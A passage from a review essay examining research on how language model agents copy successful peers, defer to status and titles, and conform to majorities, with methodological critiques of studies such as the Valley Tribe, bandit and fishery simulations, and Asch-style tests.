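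Yuri also did nothing to earn his wealth, since he had more than 16 times as many health points as a follower before he shared any food or formed any alliance. A follower who concluded that sharing had made Yuri rich would be making an understandable mistake, which the theory predicts when learners can't tell which of a successful person's habits matter. But the study includes no useless habit, such as a prayer before hunting, so it doesn't show whether agents copy everything about a successful role model or only what looks helpful.

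The instructions also favoured cooperation. The prompt for choosing an action described exploitation and robbery as "morally questionable", and the sample answer for rating others expressed admiration for an agent who shared food despite having little. If these prompts were the same in every condition, they can't explain why selfish followers became more common with a successful Yuri but not with a failing one. They could help explain why prosocial followers became more common in both cases.

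The reflection prompt matters most because followers revise their values at that step, but the one that Liao and colleagues print belongs to a different task. In it, the agent is an officer who allocates emergency medical supplies during a disaster and must consider what the recipients thought of the allocation. This is probably a copying error. Readers therefore can't check from the paper how strongly the real prompt encouraged followers to bring their values closer to Yuri's.

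The SVO score may also make the followers look more altruistic than they were. *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership* (Faulkner, Deshpande and colleagues, 2026) uses social value orientation in its usual sense, as an angle representing how an agent weighs its own reward against the average reward of the others. The angle is 0 degrees for an agent that cares only about its own reward and 90 degrees for one that cares only about the others'. The score in the Valley Tribe instead adds up attitudes towards kinds of action. A selfish follower that comes to value alliances because they help it survive gets a higher score, although its concern for others hasn't changed and its angle would be the same.

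The selfish followers may not have been fully selfish even at the start. *The Failure Happens Before the Drift* found that agents often fail to adopt the values in their instructions at all. In the first game, the selfish group's average score was above zero by day 4, surprisingly soon for agents told to care about nobody. But these followers exploited the valley more than the others throughout, so the instructions did affect their behavior.

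Liao and colleagues compared their agents with people using a survey that received 215 valid responses. Respondents read short scenes set in the valley and chose what to do. In the four scenes with Yuri, they chose a cooperative option 62.1 per cent of the time and exploitation 10.0 per cent of the time. In the four scenes without him, they chose a cooperative option 35.7 per cent of the time and exploitation 26.8 per cent of the time.

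But the scenes differed in much more than Yuri's presence. One scene with Yuri describes the respondent as someone who values the tribe's prosperity and sees a struggling neighbour, while one without him describes the respondent as someone who wants to maximise personal resources. Respondents could also choose exploitation in only two of the four scenes with Yuri, compared with three of the four without him, which by itself would lower the first figure. The two most similar scenes with and without Yuri are about a selfish person who has been warned about exploiting the valley. In these, 54.5 per cent chose an alliance when Yuri was present and 33.6 per cent when he was not. The difference is still sizeable, but in the scene with Yuri the respondent also reads that his alliance is gaining support and is given a hint that exploitation may not last.

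### Which bias did the agents show?

Liao and colleagues asked whether followers copy an exemplar because his methods work or because they want to belong. In their abstract, they favour belonging and describe "identity-driven conformity". But their ablation points to the first explanation for selfish followers, who barely changed when Yuri's cooperation stopped working. Discussing that result, they write that followers emulate "the perceived success" of prosocial behaviour, not the behaviour for its own sake. This is success bias, or possibly individual learning if the followers' own alliances also failed.

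Conformist transmission describes the first game poorly, because Liao and colleagues never varied how many members of the tribe held a value, and Yuri was only one of eight members. They also didn't vary group membership, so they could not show that identity was responsible.

*Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group* (October 2026) tested eight agents in two arbitrarily named groups, who handed out points over ten rounds. Across the twelve models that showed an effect of group labels, the median effect fell from about 6 points to about 2 when agents could keep points for themselves. The study also varied what agents had seen their group do, which mattered more. On all fifteen models, favouritism nearly disappeared when the group's past behaviour was even-handed, and reversed when the group had favoured outsiders. An agent in the Valley Tribe may likewise have been responding to the behaviour it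 read about in the digest rather than to a sense of belonging.

The Chosen One game comes closest to prestige bias, because the chosen agent had a reputation before it had achieved anything. But that reputation came from a prophecy, which is a first-order cue, rather than from agents seeing others defer to it. The digest reported alliances, so followers could have noticed many agents seeking out the Chosen One, but Liao and colleagues did not separate that signal from the prophecy. Their main evidence was ratings of the chosen agent, and high ratings show that the others admired it but not that they copied its values.

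No direct replication of the Valley Tribe on newer models seems to have appeared by early December 2026. *Social Catalysts, Not Moral Agents* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, February 2026) is the nearest independent test, though slightly older. In it, groups of ten played a public goods game, with agents running on GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash or DeepSeek-V3. In each of ten rounds, agents chose what share of their wealth to put into a pot, which was tripled and split equally. Some groups included one or two programmed players that always gave everything.

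Without these generous players, contributions declined from round to round. One generous player almost stopped the decline, and two reversed it. Success bias can't explain this, because a player who gives everything away always ends a round with less than an equally wealthy player who gives less. In half of the games, agents saw only the group's average contribution, so they couldn't have identified an exemplar. They may simply have responded to a group in which more players were giving.

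Hu and colleagues also asked the agents what they expected others to contribute. Relative to those expectations, agents in groups with generous players gave less than agents in groups without them. Having played with generous players made no detectable difference, on average, to how much agents gave in a final one-round game with strangers, so whatever they had learned mostly did not carry over. A partial exception was GPT-4.1, which remained more generous if it had played with two generous players and everyone's contributions had been public.

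Neither study tested the most revealing role model, a rich miser who is the only successful person in the valley from the first day. Korg always had Yuri as a rival, and Yuri turned selfish only after two weeks of generosity. If followers moved towards a lone miser as readily as they moved towards Yuri, success bias would be a good explanation. If they moved less, or became more generous anyway, the values GPT-4o already leaned towards would explain part of what looked like Yuri's influence.

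## Do language model agents copy success when they can see who is succeeding?

Liao and colleagues chose the role model for their followers and asked them to compare themselves with him every day, but an agent working among several peers has to decide for itself whom to copy, if anyone. Researchers have since told agents how well their peers were doing and let them choose, mostly in tasks with a measurable best answer, like the arrowhead and crop tasks in the human experiments. The agents copied a great deal and soon became alike, but there is surprisingly little evidence that they preferred to copy the peers who were doing best.

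### A search for the highest hill

In 2012 Mason and Watts published an experiment on how groups of people search for good solutions. Sixteen players look for the highest point in a hidden landscape. In each of 15 rounds, every player picks a square on a grid and learns its score, up to 100. Players also see which squares their three neighbours in a fixed network pick and the scores of those squares. A player who has found a square worth 60 can stay near it, move next to a neighbour who is scoring 75, or try somewhere new in the hope of finding the highest point.

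In *Collaborative Spatial Learning with Multi-LLM Agents in Networked Social Experiments*, He, Kuhlman and Deng (2026) gave this task to language model agents. All the agents ran on gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that OpenAI released in 2025. The researchers told agents to choose their first move at random in half of the 960 games, and gave no advice about it in the rest. They compared the agents with people in 232 of the original games, and with two statistical programs that estimated the landscape from the same information.

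They counted a turn as copying if the chosen square was within three squares of any neighbour's choice in the previous round. They also correlated how often each player copied with how much it earned.

| Players | Turns counted as copying | Correlation of copying with payoff | Average distance between players in the last round |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 54% | 0.69 | 10 squares |
| Agents, no advice on first move | 77% | 0.25 | 2–3 squares |
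| Agents told to start at random | 86% | 0.42 | 2–3 squares |
| Statistical programs | 74–75% | 0.87–0.90 | 2–3 squares |

People started about 43 squares apart on average and finished 10 apart, so they kept some variety. Agents that started at random were about as spread out at first, but nearly all finished in one small area. Agents without advice had almost no variety from the start, choosing the exact centre of the grid in 7,677 of 7,680 first moves, before they had seen what any neighbour did.

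The statistical programs copied about as often as the agents and did much better, so frequent copying was not in itself the agents' problem. The programs found a square worth at least 99 in 91 to 99 per cent of games, depending on how rugged the landscape was. Agents did so in 62 to 76 per cent of games if they started at random and in 25 to 54 per cent if they didn't. The one sentence telling agents to start at random raised their average payoff by 9.4 points, more than three times the difference between the best and worst networks.

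He and colleagues conclude that the agents' copying was largely "positional", meaning that agents moved to where their neighbours were, mostly regardless of what those neighbours earned. The correlations fit this interpretation, since differences in copying account for about 48 per cent of the variation in people's payoffs, but for only 6 per cent among agents without advice and 18 per cent among those that started at random.

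These correlations don't show whom the agents copied. Suppose an agent's three neighbours are earning 30, 50 and 80. The agent gets the same copying score whether it moves next to the neighbour earning 80 or the one earning 30. If every agent always followed its best neighbour, all would have the same copying rate, so that rate would not correlate with payoff. A better test would record how often agents moved towards the highest-earning of their three neighbours.

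The measure also counts some turns on which an agent may have copied nobody. An agent that finds a good square alone and stays there counts as a copier once a neighbour arrives. When all 16 agents are within two or three squares of one another, almost any small move counts as copying. The figures of 77 and 86 per cent therefore partly reflect the agents' convergence, as well as what caused it. He and colleagues used only one model and one set of instructions, so other models may behave differently.

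The loss of variety also made the network matter less by the end of the game. Mason and Watts had found that people earned more in networks where information had fewer steps to travel, although an earlier simulation had predicted the opposite. Their explanation was that people copied loosely and only in part, which left enough variety for fast communication to be useful. Agents that started at random also earned more in such networks over the whole game, but the network made no detectable difference by the last round, when most of them had gathered in the same place and had little left to learn from their neighbours.

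### Good copies and a narrower search

In *From Solo to Social Learning*, Jha, Kleiman-Weiner and Jaques (September 2026) tested more directly whether the choices agents copied were good. In their bandit task, named after slot machines, ten agents choose among 25 arms for 100 rounds. Each arm's payoff varies around its own fixed average, so an agent has to try an arm to learn roughly what it pays. Before pulling an arm, an agent can look at one peer's last choice and payoff.

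Looking uses some of the agent's budget of 4,096 tokens (the small pieces of text that a model generates) for the round. An agent that uses them all deciding whom to watch earns nothing. This resembles the experiments in which people had to pay to see others' scores, except that here the number of tokens used depends on how long the agent deliberates.

Agents running on GPT-OSS-20B, a smaller relative of the model in the search task, mostly copied good options. Jha and colleagues looked at the cases in which an agent pulled a copied arm and had already found at least one arm by itself. In 93.2 per cent of them, the copied arm had a higher average payoff than the best one the agent had found alone. Agents therefore rarely made themselves worse off by copying. This doesn't mean that they nearly always found the best arm available, because a copied arm can easily beat the best one found by an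 agent that has explored very little.

The groups gained much less than this would suggest. Compared with agents that could not see peers, total earnings changed by +1.5 per cent with Qwen3-14B, +4.0 per cent with Ministral-3-14B and −20.7 per cent with GPT-OSS-20B. None of these differences was statistically significant, with only eight groups per condition for each model. GPT-OSS agents did earn clearly less per token used, about half as much as agents working alone.

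The peers' information was useful, since a simple program earned about 0.26 more per round when it could observe peers than when it could not. The language model agents lost this advantage because GPT-OSS groups quickly settled on a few arms and stopped trying the rest, while Qwen agents often ran out of tokens. Qwen agents completed a pull in 81 per cent of rounds when they could look at peers, compared with 98 per cent when they couldn't.

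Jha and colleagues tried to fix each problem separately. They reserved half the budget for pulling an arm, which solved most of Qwen's difficulty. In another test, they blocked copying on a random 15 per cent of turns and made the agent pull an arm it had neither tried nor seen, if one remained. GPT-OSS groups then used a wider range of arms. With either change, agents that could copy did not reliably outperform agents that worked alone under the same rules. The agents seem to have lacked a good sense of when to copy and when to explore, not just the time or opportunity to do so.

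This is close to what Rogers's model predicts, in which copying helps the individual copier but leaves the group no better off because too few members search for themselves. A version of the task with an unlimited supply of arms gives some further support. When payoffs stayed fixed, GPT-OSS groups that could copy earned 0.82 more per round than groups that couldn't, though the standard error of 0.47 makes even this advantage uncertain. The estimated advantage nearly disappeared when payoffs changed every 25 rounds and was slightly negative when they changed every ten.

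### Five agents and one ancestor

Agents cannot improve the arms of a bandit, so Jha and colleagues ran another experiment, using skill files, which are written instructions that an agent reads before attempting a task. The task was to answer questions while meeting several requirements that a program could check. All five agents in a group began with the same file. In each of 49 rounds, an agent could revise one of its files, test one, leave its collection unchanged or, in some groups, copy the file a peer had last used. The agents' weights stayed fixed, so anything they learned was in the text.

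A lineage here is all the files that descend from one agent's first revision of the starting file. If one agent adds a line about checking word counts, a second copies that file and adds a line about punctuation, and a third shortens the result, all three versions belong to the same lineage. Jha and colleagues counted the lineages still in use after the last round.

| Model | Lineages in use, working alone | Lineages in use, able to copy | Rounds spent copying |
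|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 4.83 | 1.00 | 36% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 5.00 | 2.33 | 8% |

With GPT-OSS, all five agents in a group typically ended up using descendants of a single early revision. Their files could still differ, because agents kept revising what they copied. In the final round, 83 per cent of the GPT-OSS files and 57 per cent of the GLM files had at some point been copied by another agent and then revised further. The agents were building on one another's work, as people do when they improve a borrowed arrowhead.

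Copying saved effort or time without clearly improving the result. GPT-OSS groups used about a third fewer tokens while learning, partly because copied files did not need the full test required for each new revision. GLM groups found useful files sooner, but groups of solo workers had almost caught up by the end. When Jha and colleagues compared groups that had used the same number of tokens, copying added 0.14 percentage points to accuracy with GPT-OSS and 0.98 with GLM, but neither gain was statistically distinguishable from zero.

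The timing of copying mattered more. In a further test, each GLM agent had to copy exactly four times, either within the first ten rounds or at intervals through the whole run. Agents that spread their copying out finished 2.4 percentage points ahead of those that copied early, and 3 points ahead of agents working alone. About a fifth of the files that early copiers took were still the original one, because their peers hadn't had time to improve it. A group can therefore benefit from a little copying if its members first improve their own work.

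The agents mostly copied the peers at the top of the list. These peers had no better test scores than the others, and the peers that agents chose scored only slightly above average. This is weak evidence against success bias, though, because an agent saw a peer's latest score only after choosing that peer. To favour successful peers, it would have had to remember who had done well before. The list was also always in the same order, so Jha and colleagues can't tell whether agents preferred the top position or had come to prefer particular peers.

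### Why both results can be true

The weak correlations in the search task are compatible with the 93 per cent of good copies in the bandit task, because an agent can make a sensible choice each time it copies and still end up in a group that does badly. Suppose an agent on a small hill is earning 40 and sees a neighbour earning 70 on a larger one. Moving there is an improvement, but if the other agents also move there, nobody is left to find the summit worth 100. The agents that copied most might then earn no more than the rest, even though each copy improved on what the copier had before.

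The two studies also measured different decisions. Jha and colleagues compared a copied option with what the agent had found alone, while He and colleagues compared agents that copied often with agents that copied less. In the first comparison, an agent could do better than it had alone by copying any neighbour who was ahead of it, even if that neighbour wasn't the most successful one. Neither study shows that agents compared their peers and chose the most successful one, as most of Mesoudi's arrowhead designers did when they copied.

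In both studies, the groups became more uniform than they would have without copying, or than people did in the same task. People in the quiz experiments usually relied on their own answers. The agents in the search task copied on most turns, so they lacked one safeguard that human groups have against settling too early on a mediocre solution.

### A lake where overfishing looks like success

In a shared fishery, unlike in the hill and bandit tasks, one agent's success can reduce what is left for the others, and the agent that earns most today may be emptying the lake. *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (Gupta, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) simulates a village of ten fishers, each of whom needs a fixed amount of fish a day to survive. A fisher's catch is proportional to its effort and to the number of fish in the lake. The remaining fish then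 breed. With 150 fish left in a lake that can hold 300, the stock grows by 45 before the next round in the rich version of the lake, but by only 15 in the harsh one.

Gupta and colleagues first tested the village with simple programmed agents. Each agent *i* meets a random agent *k* and copies it with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−δ(P_k − P_i)))

where P_k and P_i are their payoffs and δ measures how strongly agents respond to the difference. This is called a logit rule. If the payoffs are equal, the chance of copying is 50 per cent. If the other agent is ahead by enough that δ times the difference is 2, the chance is 88 per cent, and if it is behind by the same amount, 12 per cent. An agent that copies takes over the other's fishing effort, its readiness to monitor others and its belief about how much a person ought to catch. The rule therefore assumes what is uncertain about people, that they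 take on a successful person's values along with the behaviour.

The language model agents follow no such rule. In the prompts in Gupta and colleagues' 2025 preprint, each agent is told that it observes every villager's effort and total payoff and is asked to update its personal strategy, but it isn't told to copy anyone. Any success bias has to come from how the model responds to this information, which makes the test more natural than the Valley Tribe. But an agent may also change its strategy for other reasons, such as a shrinking catch, and the study doesn't report how often agents moved towards the strategies of richer villagers.

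Agents began with either generous rules of thumb, such as "Preserve the lake for future generations", or selfish ones, such as "Maximize your catch while the fish are abundant". They could also vote on a policy for the whole village. Gupta and colleagues removed the information about peers, the vote, or both, and counted the rounds until the fish stock collapsed or the first villager starved, up to a maximum of 50. They tested GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B, all from 2025 or earlier.

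Villages with neither peer learning nor voting lasted 16.2 rounds on average, and those with peer learning alone lasted only slightly longer, at 17.6. Gupta and colleagues describe the peer-learning condition as often unstable, especially when villagers started out selfish, and suggest that agents imitated short-term winners. The theory would predict this, because the hardest-working fisher has the biggest catch until the lake is empty. Copying the top earner therefore spreads overfishing, just as it spreads free riding in a public goods game. When villagers began with generous rules, peer learning alone sometimes worked well.

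Villages that started out selfish and could vote but not learn from peers lasted 38.2 rounds. Gupta and colleagues take this as a sign that social learning can make a selfish village less stable, because voting alone sometimes did better than voting and social learning together. However, the statistical test they report compares these villages with the average of 27.1 rounds for voting alone, not with villages that had both voting and social learning. With ten runs per condition, it is plausible but not firmly established that social learning did harm.

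The choice of model mattered much more than the villagers' starting values. In the rich version of the lake, it accounted for 28 per cent of the variation in how long villages lasted, compared with 2 per cent for the initial mix of selfish and generous villagers. Villages running on DeepSeek-R1 often survived to the 50-round limit, while those running on GPT-4o or Claude Sonnet 4 typically lasted about 30 rounds. Agents from the same model family also ended up with similar norms, which copying alone can't explain.

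### When software picks the winners

An experimenter can also allow only successful strategies to spread. *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, December 2024) did this with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Flash and GPT-4o, all since superseded. Twelve agents played a donor game, in which one player gives up some of its resources and another receives double that amount. No agent met the same partner twice, but donors could see how much the recipient had given in its last turn as a donor, and so could reward generosity.

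After 12 rounds, the software removed all but the six richest agents. Six newcomers read the survivors' strategies and final scores, and the researchers asked them to modify these strategies to make their own. The process continued for ten generations. This setup creates an artificial success bias, because even a newcomer with no interest in success would see only the strategies of successful agents.

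Under the same procedure, average resources rose over the generations with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, fell in all five runs with GPT-4o and showed no reliable trend with Gemini 1.5 Flash. One example Claude strategy from the first generation opened by donating 40 per cent, and one from the tenth opened by donating 62 per cent. The corresponding GPT-4o examples opened with 20 and 6 per cent.

Part of the explanation may be that generosity helped agents succeed in some groups but not in others. Selection favoured more generous agents in six generations of the best Claude run and in two of the best GPT-4o run. Claude's results also varied a lot with how a run began. The three runs in which cooperation took hold started with average donations of 50, 53 and 54 per cent, and the two in which it didn't started at 44 and 47. Vallinder and Hughes suggest a threshold of initial generosity, but five runs are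 too few to establish one.

Another possible cause is the way newcomers rewrote the advice. New Claude agents were often more generous than the survivors they had learned from, while new GPT-4o agents were often less generous. If each rewriting moves a strategy a little towards the model's own tendency, a group will drift in that direction whether or not success plays a part. Vallinder and Hughes acknowledged that they couldn't separate this drift from the effect of selection.

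*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, October 2026) added the missing comparison between copying profitable agents and copying random ones. Groups of 20 agents running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 did arithmetic for 25 rounds. When an agent ran out of money, the software replaced it with a new agent, whose instructions were a rewritten copy of those used by one of the five most profitable agents. In a neutral condition, the software removed two agents at random each round and copied random survivors.

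When wrong answers were heavily penalised, accuracy rose from 37 to 94 per cent when agents copied success and from 38 to 67 per cent when they copied at random. With ten runs per condition, the rise under random copying was not statistically significant, but final accuracy was significantly higher when agents copied success. Copying success therefore had an effect of its own, but without the random-copying condition, researchers might have credited it with the whole rise.

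In another condition, agents paid for every token they produced and wrong answers carried no penalty. Accuracy fell to 10 per cent. The instructions that spread told agents to answer without showing any working, and the model makes far more mistakes when it doesn't work through a sum. Unlike the hunter's prayer, which spreads only because a successful man happens to say it, brevity itself reduced accuracy, so copying the most profitable agents did harm that nobody had set out to do. The agents could not have intended it, since they knew nothing about the payments or their own results.

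Tests of newer models have not settled whether selection for success makes agents more cooperative. In *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems*, Zúñiga Bolívar (May 2026) had GPT-5.4 Mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro write aggressive, cooperative and neutral strategies for a repeated two-player game. In each round, both players earn 3 if they both cooperate and 1 if neither does. If only one cooperates, that player earns nothing and the other earns 5. Software then ran a Moran process, in which strategies that earn more are more likely to replace others, until all 12 members of a group had the same type of strategy.

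When the three types were equally common at first, groups ended up cooperative more often than aggressive for all four models. Cooperation was the most common outcome in 10 of the 12 combinations of model and prompt, and a neutral type narrowly beat it in the other two. Cooperation did well because cooperators could retaliate. Averaged over the three types of opponent, GPT-5.4 Mini's cooperative strategies scored about 2.3 points a round and its aggressive ones about 1.1. Success bias spread cooperation here, as it did among villagers who fined free riders, because cheating no longer gave an advantage.

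Aggression did better when eight of the 12 agents began as aggressive and each move had a 10 per cent chance of flipping by accident. It then became the most common outcome for every model and prompt. But in nine of the 12 combinations of model and prompt, aggression won slightly less often than the two thirds of the time we would expect if payoffs made no difference.

GPT-5.4 Mini was the most cooperative of the four models, whereas GPT-4o had been the least cooperative in the donor game. But the games were different, and Zúñiga Bolívar also describes work by Willis and colleagues in which newer models made outcomes worse in groups of hundreds of agents. So there is no clear trend from older to newer models. These studies also provide little evidence about whether a language model prefers to copy success, because the software controlled the copying.

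### Which predictions about success bias hold?

Fast convergence is the best-supported prediction. Agents in the search task gathered in one area within a few rounds, and GPT-OSS groups in the bandit task soon narrowed their choices to a few arms. Groups lost variety with several models and in tasks as different as finding a hill and writing instructions.

Lost variety is evidence of copying, but not necessarily of copying the successful. In the arithmetic market, the 20 founding lineages fell to 6.7 on average under random copying, compared with 5.1 when accuracy determined who survived and 1.3 when token use did. For the skill files, a rough calculation suggests that if each act of copying had replaced an agent's file with a random peer's, five agents copying as often as GPT-OSS did would have shared a single ancestor after about a dozen of the 49 rounds. The loss of lineages would therefore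 be unsurprising even if the agents had ignored scores.

The prediction that copying does not necessarily make a group better off also held up fairly well. In both of the main experiments by Jha and colleagues, agents that could copy had no clear advantage over agents working alone with the same budget. The exception was GLM with copying spread over the whole run, which fits the idea that groups benefit when their members copy selectively and keep improving what they have.

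Evidence that agents choose successful peers is mixed. Agents usually copied options better than their own, but the studies either didn't record which peer an agent preferred or hid the peers' current scores until it had chosen. Wang and colleagues asked models from six families which rule they would use to decide whom to copy. The models slightly preferred to pick a successful group and then copy a successful member of it, and they ranked copying successful individuals just above copying random members of successful groups. Since the models only stated a preference, we can't tell whether they would follow it when shown their neighbours' results.

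An experiment like Mesoudi's would settle much of this. It would show agents several peers with different scores and designs, change the order of the list each time, and record whose design each agent copied. Some of the top scorers should also hold opinions unrelated to the task. Liao and colleagues inferred from the Valley Tribe that an agent that copies a successful peer's method also adopts its values, but none of these studies tested this.

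## Do language model agents follow status and majorities as people do?

When people can't see who is succeeding, they tend to copy prestigious people or the majority. Language model agents often lack this information too. For example, an agent may receive a message from a "senior reviewer", or the same answer from four peers, with nothing in its context to show who has been right before. Researchers can isolate the effect of each cue on agents by changing only a speaker's title or one peer's vote.

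### The same argument from a higher rank

In *Do LLM Agents Mirror Socio-Cognitive Effects in Power-Asymmetric Conversations?*, Vijjini, Manjunath and Chaturvedi (2026) gave pairs of agents unequal roles, such as principal and teacher or head chef and sous chef. One agent tried to change the other's mind, using the same opening arguments whether it held the higher or the lower rank. GPT-5 judged whether it had succeeded, and human annotators agreed with about four fifths of these judgements.

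With Qwen 2.5 7B, the persuader succeeded in 25.0 per cent of conversations when it held the lower rank and 30.9 per cent when it held the higher one, a difference of about one conversation in 17. With GPT-5, the rates were 15.7 and 18.2 per cent, a difference of about one in 40. Larger models generally showed smaller gaps. In a separate comparison, the gap was 4.7 points for Qwen 2.5 7B and 1.8 for the 72B version. Psychologists have documented the same bias in people since the 1950s, but this study did not test pairs of people, so it doesn't show whether the bias is larger or smaller in models. Newer models have since replaced all the ones tested.

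The bias was also hard to remove without making the agents resist almost all persuasion, whoever it came from. When Vijjini and colleagues instructed GPT-5 to show no authority bias, the gap in success rates fell to 0.2 points, but the rates themselves fell to 1.6 and 1.8 per cent.

In *Who Endorsed It?*, Mammen, Joswin and Venkitachalam (2026) used four ranks instead of two. They gave eleven open models of up to 32 billion parameters multiple-choice questions in mathematics, law and medicine, followed by a line such as "A board-certified physician thinks the answer is B". DeepSeek-R1-Qwen3-8B answered 54.3 per cent of one set of medical questions correctly without a hint. A wrong hint lowered its accuracy by 1.9 percentage points if it came from a first-year student, 3.3 from a third-year student, 9.3 from a chief resident and 35.6 from a physician, so most of the increase came between chief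 resident and physician.

Some of the other results don't look like deference. On the same questions, a correct hint from a first-year student lowered that model's accuracy by 12.7 points, and a wrong one raised Qwen-2.5-14B's accuracy by 18.1 points. Mammen and colleagues took each answer from the probabilities of the option letters, without letting the model write anything first, so the extra line containing the hint may have changed how some models handled the format. Comparing hints from different ranks is therefore safer than comparing a hint with no hint. The method also can't show whether reasoning models resist experts better when they can reason first.

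*Who Convinced Whom?* (Batra, Thukral and colleagues, 2026) separated the effect of a peer's title from the effect of its track record. The study showed an agent a peer's argument for an answer the agent had not chosen, and described the peer as either a tenured professor or an ordinary member of the public, with a strong, poor or unknown track record on similar questions. The table converts the results into the chance that an agent would adopt the peer's answer after a change in the peer's description, if that chance had been 50% before the change.

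| Model | Professor instead of member of the public | Strong instead of poor track record |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 52% | 64% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 50% | 71% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 69% | 87% |

Track record mattered more than title in all three models. A professor with a poor record had less influence than a peer with no description. Brand and colleagues' quiz players similarly relied on prestige mainly when they couldn't see scores. But these are small models, and the agents' only evidence of success was a phrase in a prompt, so the result doesn't show that agents would notice a good record by watching a peer for several rounds.

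### Titles that make their holders stubborn

A high-ranking speaker can gain influence even if nobody defers to it. In Choi, Kwon and colleagues' *Belief in Authority* (2026), two agents discussed for 12 turns which of two pieces of writing was better. One agent was always called "General Public". The other had one of nine titles, based on formal office (judge, foreman, management), personal respect (supervisor, leader, mentor) or expertise (specialist, expert, attorney).

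Choi and colleagues report that respect and expertise influenced agents more than formal office did. Their published rates support this for GPT-4o. On one set of texts, the ordinary agent's agreement with the title-holder rose between the first and fourth turns by an average of 2 points for formal office and 8 each for respect and expertise. But with DeepSeek R1, the rise was 10 points for formal office and 12 and 10 for the other two, and on a second set of texts formal office had the largest rise. DeepSeek agents already agreed so often that there was little room for a difference. Newer models have since superseded both.

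A second experiment helps explain how the titles worked. Choi and colleagues took conversations between two ordinary agents and changed only the second agent's title. With GPT-4o and the first set of texts, the two agents' initial choices matched 91 per cent of the time when neither had a title, but no more than 74 per cent of the time when the second one did. The title made its holder less ready to agree, and the ordinary agent then gave way because it was flexible with everyone. An exemplar who never changes course, like Yuri in the first game of the Valley Tribe, could pull a group towards him in the same way.

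Professional titles can have much larger effects in a chain of agents. *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a clinical pipeline in which one agent proposed the treatment that guidelines recommend and the next, playing a biased senior clinician, proposed a worse one. Two more agents checked the plan and wrote it up. When the prompt did not comment on the clinician's standing, the pipeline chose the right plan in all ten runs. When the last two agents were told that the clinician was highly experienced, the pipeline chose the wrong plan in all ten, even though the prompt also warned that authorities can be mistaken. The uniform results suggest that the runs varied very little, so the 20 runs are weaker evidence than 20 different cases would be.

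Influencing individual agents does not always shift the group's consensus. Savcisens, Dies and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Coevolution in a Social Network*, ran 1,280 simulations in which agents revised their beliefs about medical statements after reading a summary of their neighbours' beliefs. Giving agents social roles changed how individuals revised their beliefs but had minimal effect on the consensus. Adding models further trained as specialists more than doubled the shift in consensus.

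### When the strength of authority made no difference

*Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (YS, August 2026), a study of public conformity, found no sign that more authority produces more compliance. It uses 100 scenarios in which 20 agents discuss a policy, such as a return to the office five days a week. Sixteen of the agents are told that they privately oppose the policy, and the other four that they support it. The policy's backing ranges over five levels, from casual mentions by a few people to an order from a chief executive or government.

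At each level of authority behind the policy, an average of 80 to 88 per cent of the agents that privately opposed it did not oppose it in public, across eight models. The share was highest at the weakest level of authority and lowest at the next weakest. YS concludes that agents respond to the presence of a norm rather than to the strength of the authority behind it.

This is a much weaker test than changing one speaker's title. Each level had its own 20 scenarios, so a casual remark about one topic was compared with a government order about another. Most of the scenarios came from GPT-5.4, which was instructed to make dissent socially difficult at every level, so a remark among friends may have been as hard to contradict as a government order. Conformity was highest, at 96 per cent, in scenarios about social relationships. The finding is therefore compatible with the rank effects that Vijjini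 and Mammen and their colleagues measured while holding the rest of the situation fixed.

### Authority that others confer

None of these cues is prestige as Henrich and Gil-White define it, because only other learners can confer prestige. A professor's title is a first-order cue that the experimenter supplies. A manager's rank over an employee is closer to dominance, since the employee may have reason to fear the manager.

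*Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity* (Bito, Nishimoto and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest test of prestige. The researchers told an agent that it privately preferred one of two fruits for decorating a room, then showed it a record of two earlier meetings about other matters. In both meetings, agent_57 spoke first, several others said they agreed, and the group adopted its proposal by a large majority. The agent was then told that agent_57 preferred the other fruit. In the comparison condition, the agent read the same record, but the opposing preference came from someone who had not appeared in it.

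Four of the six models, all but GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.1 70B, sided with agent_57 more often than with the newcomer. This is some evidence of prestige bias, because the deference of others is a second-order cue. But unlike the newcomer, agent_57 also had a familiar name and had made winning proposals. A better comparison would use an agent that had spoken just as often but been ignored by the others, as in Chudek and colleagues' study of children.

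Bito and colleagues also tested whether influence spreads through an irrelevant sign, in this case shirt color. They added that agent_57 wore a green shirt, then had a different speaker in a green or yellow shirt give the opinion. Three models agreed more with the speaker in green, one agreed more with the speaker in yellow, and two never gave way to either. The result slightly resembles the villager's copying of a hunter's charcoal along with his feathers, but three models against one is very thin evidence.

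The researchers wrote the deference into these meetings. In Brand and colleagues' quiz, by contrast, prestige arose from the players' own choices, as runaway prestige requires. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) studies a related feedback, in which agents' recommendations create the signal that later agents see. However, it is about popular recommendations, and a group might choose a popular product without admiring anyone.

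### A unanimous wrong majority

Asch's experiments are the usual template for testing whether agents follow a majority. His participants gave the wrong answer on about 32 per cent of the trials in which everyone else had given it. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) uses a prompt containing a multiple-choice question and seven lines stating that seven previous participants all chose the same wrong option. The model must reply with a single letter.

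Language models often follow the majority of their peers. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* reviews work by Weng and colleagues, who found conformity in all eleven models they tested, though larger models were more independent. Zhu and colleagues found that models conformed more when they had more peers, when those peers sounded confident, and when the models themselves were uncertain. Morgan and colleagues found that people also conform more when they are uncertain. Qu and colleagues found that agreement among peers hurt models more when it was wrong than it helped them when it was correct.

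An Asch-style test can't show conformist transmission in the strict sense, though, which means adopting the majority's answer more often than its share of the group would predict. If all seven peers give the same answer, its share is 100 per cent, and the model can't adopt it more often than that. A model that copied one peer at random would look like a perfect conformist. To tell the two apart, researchers have to show agents a divided group.

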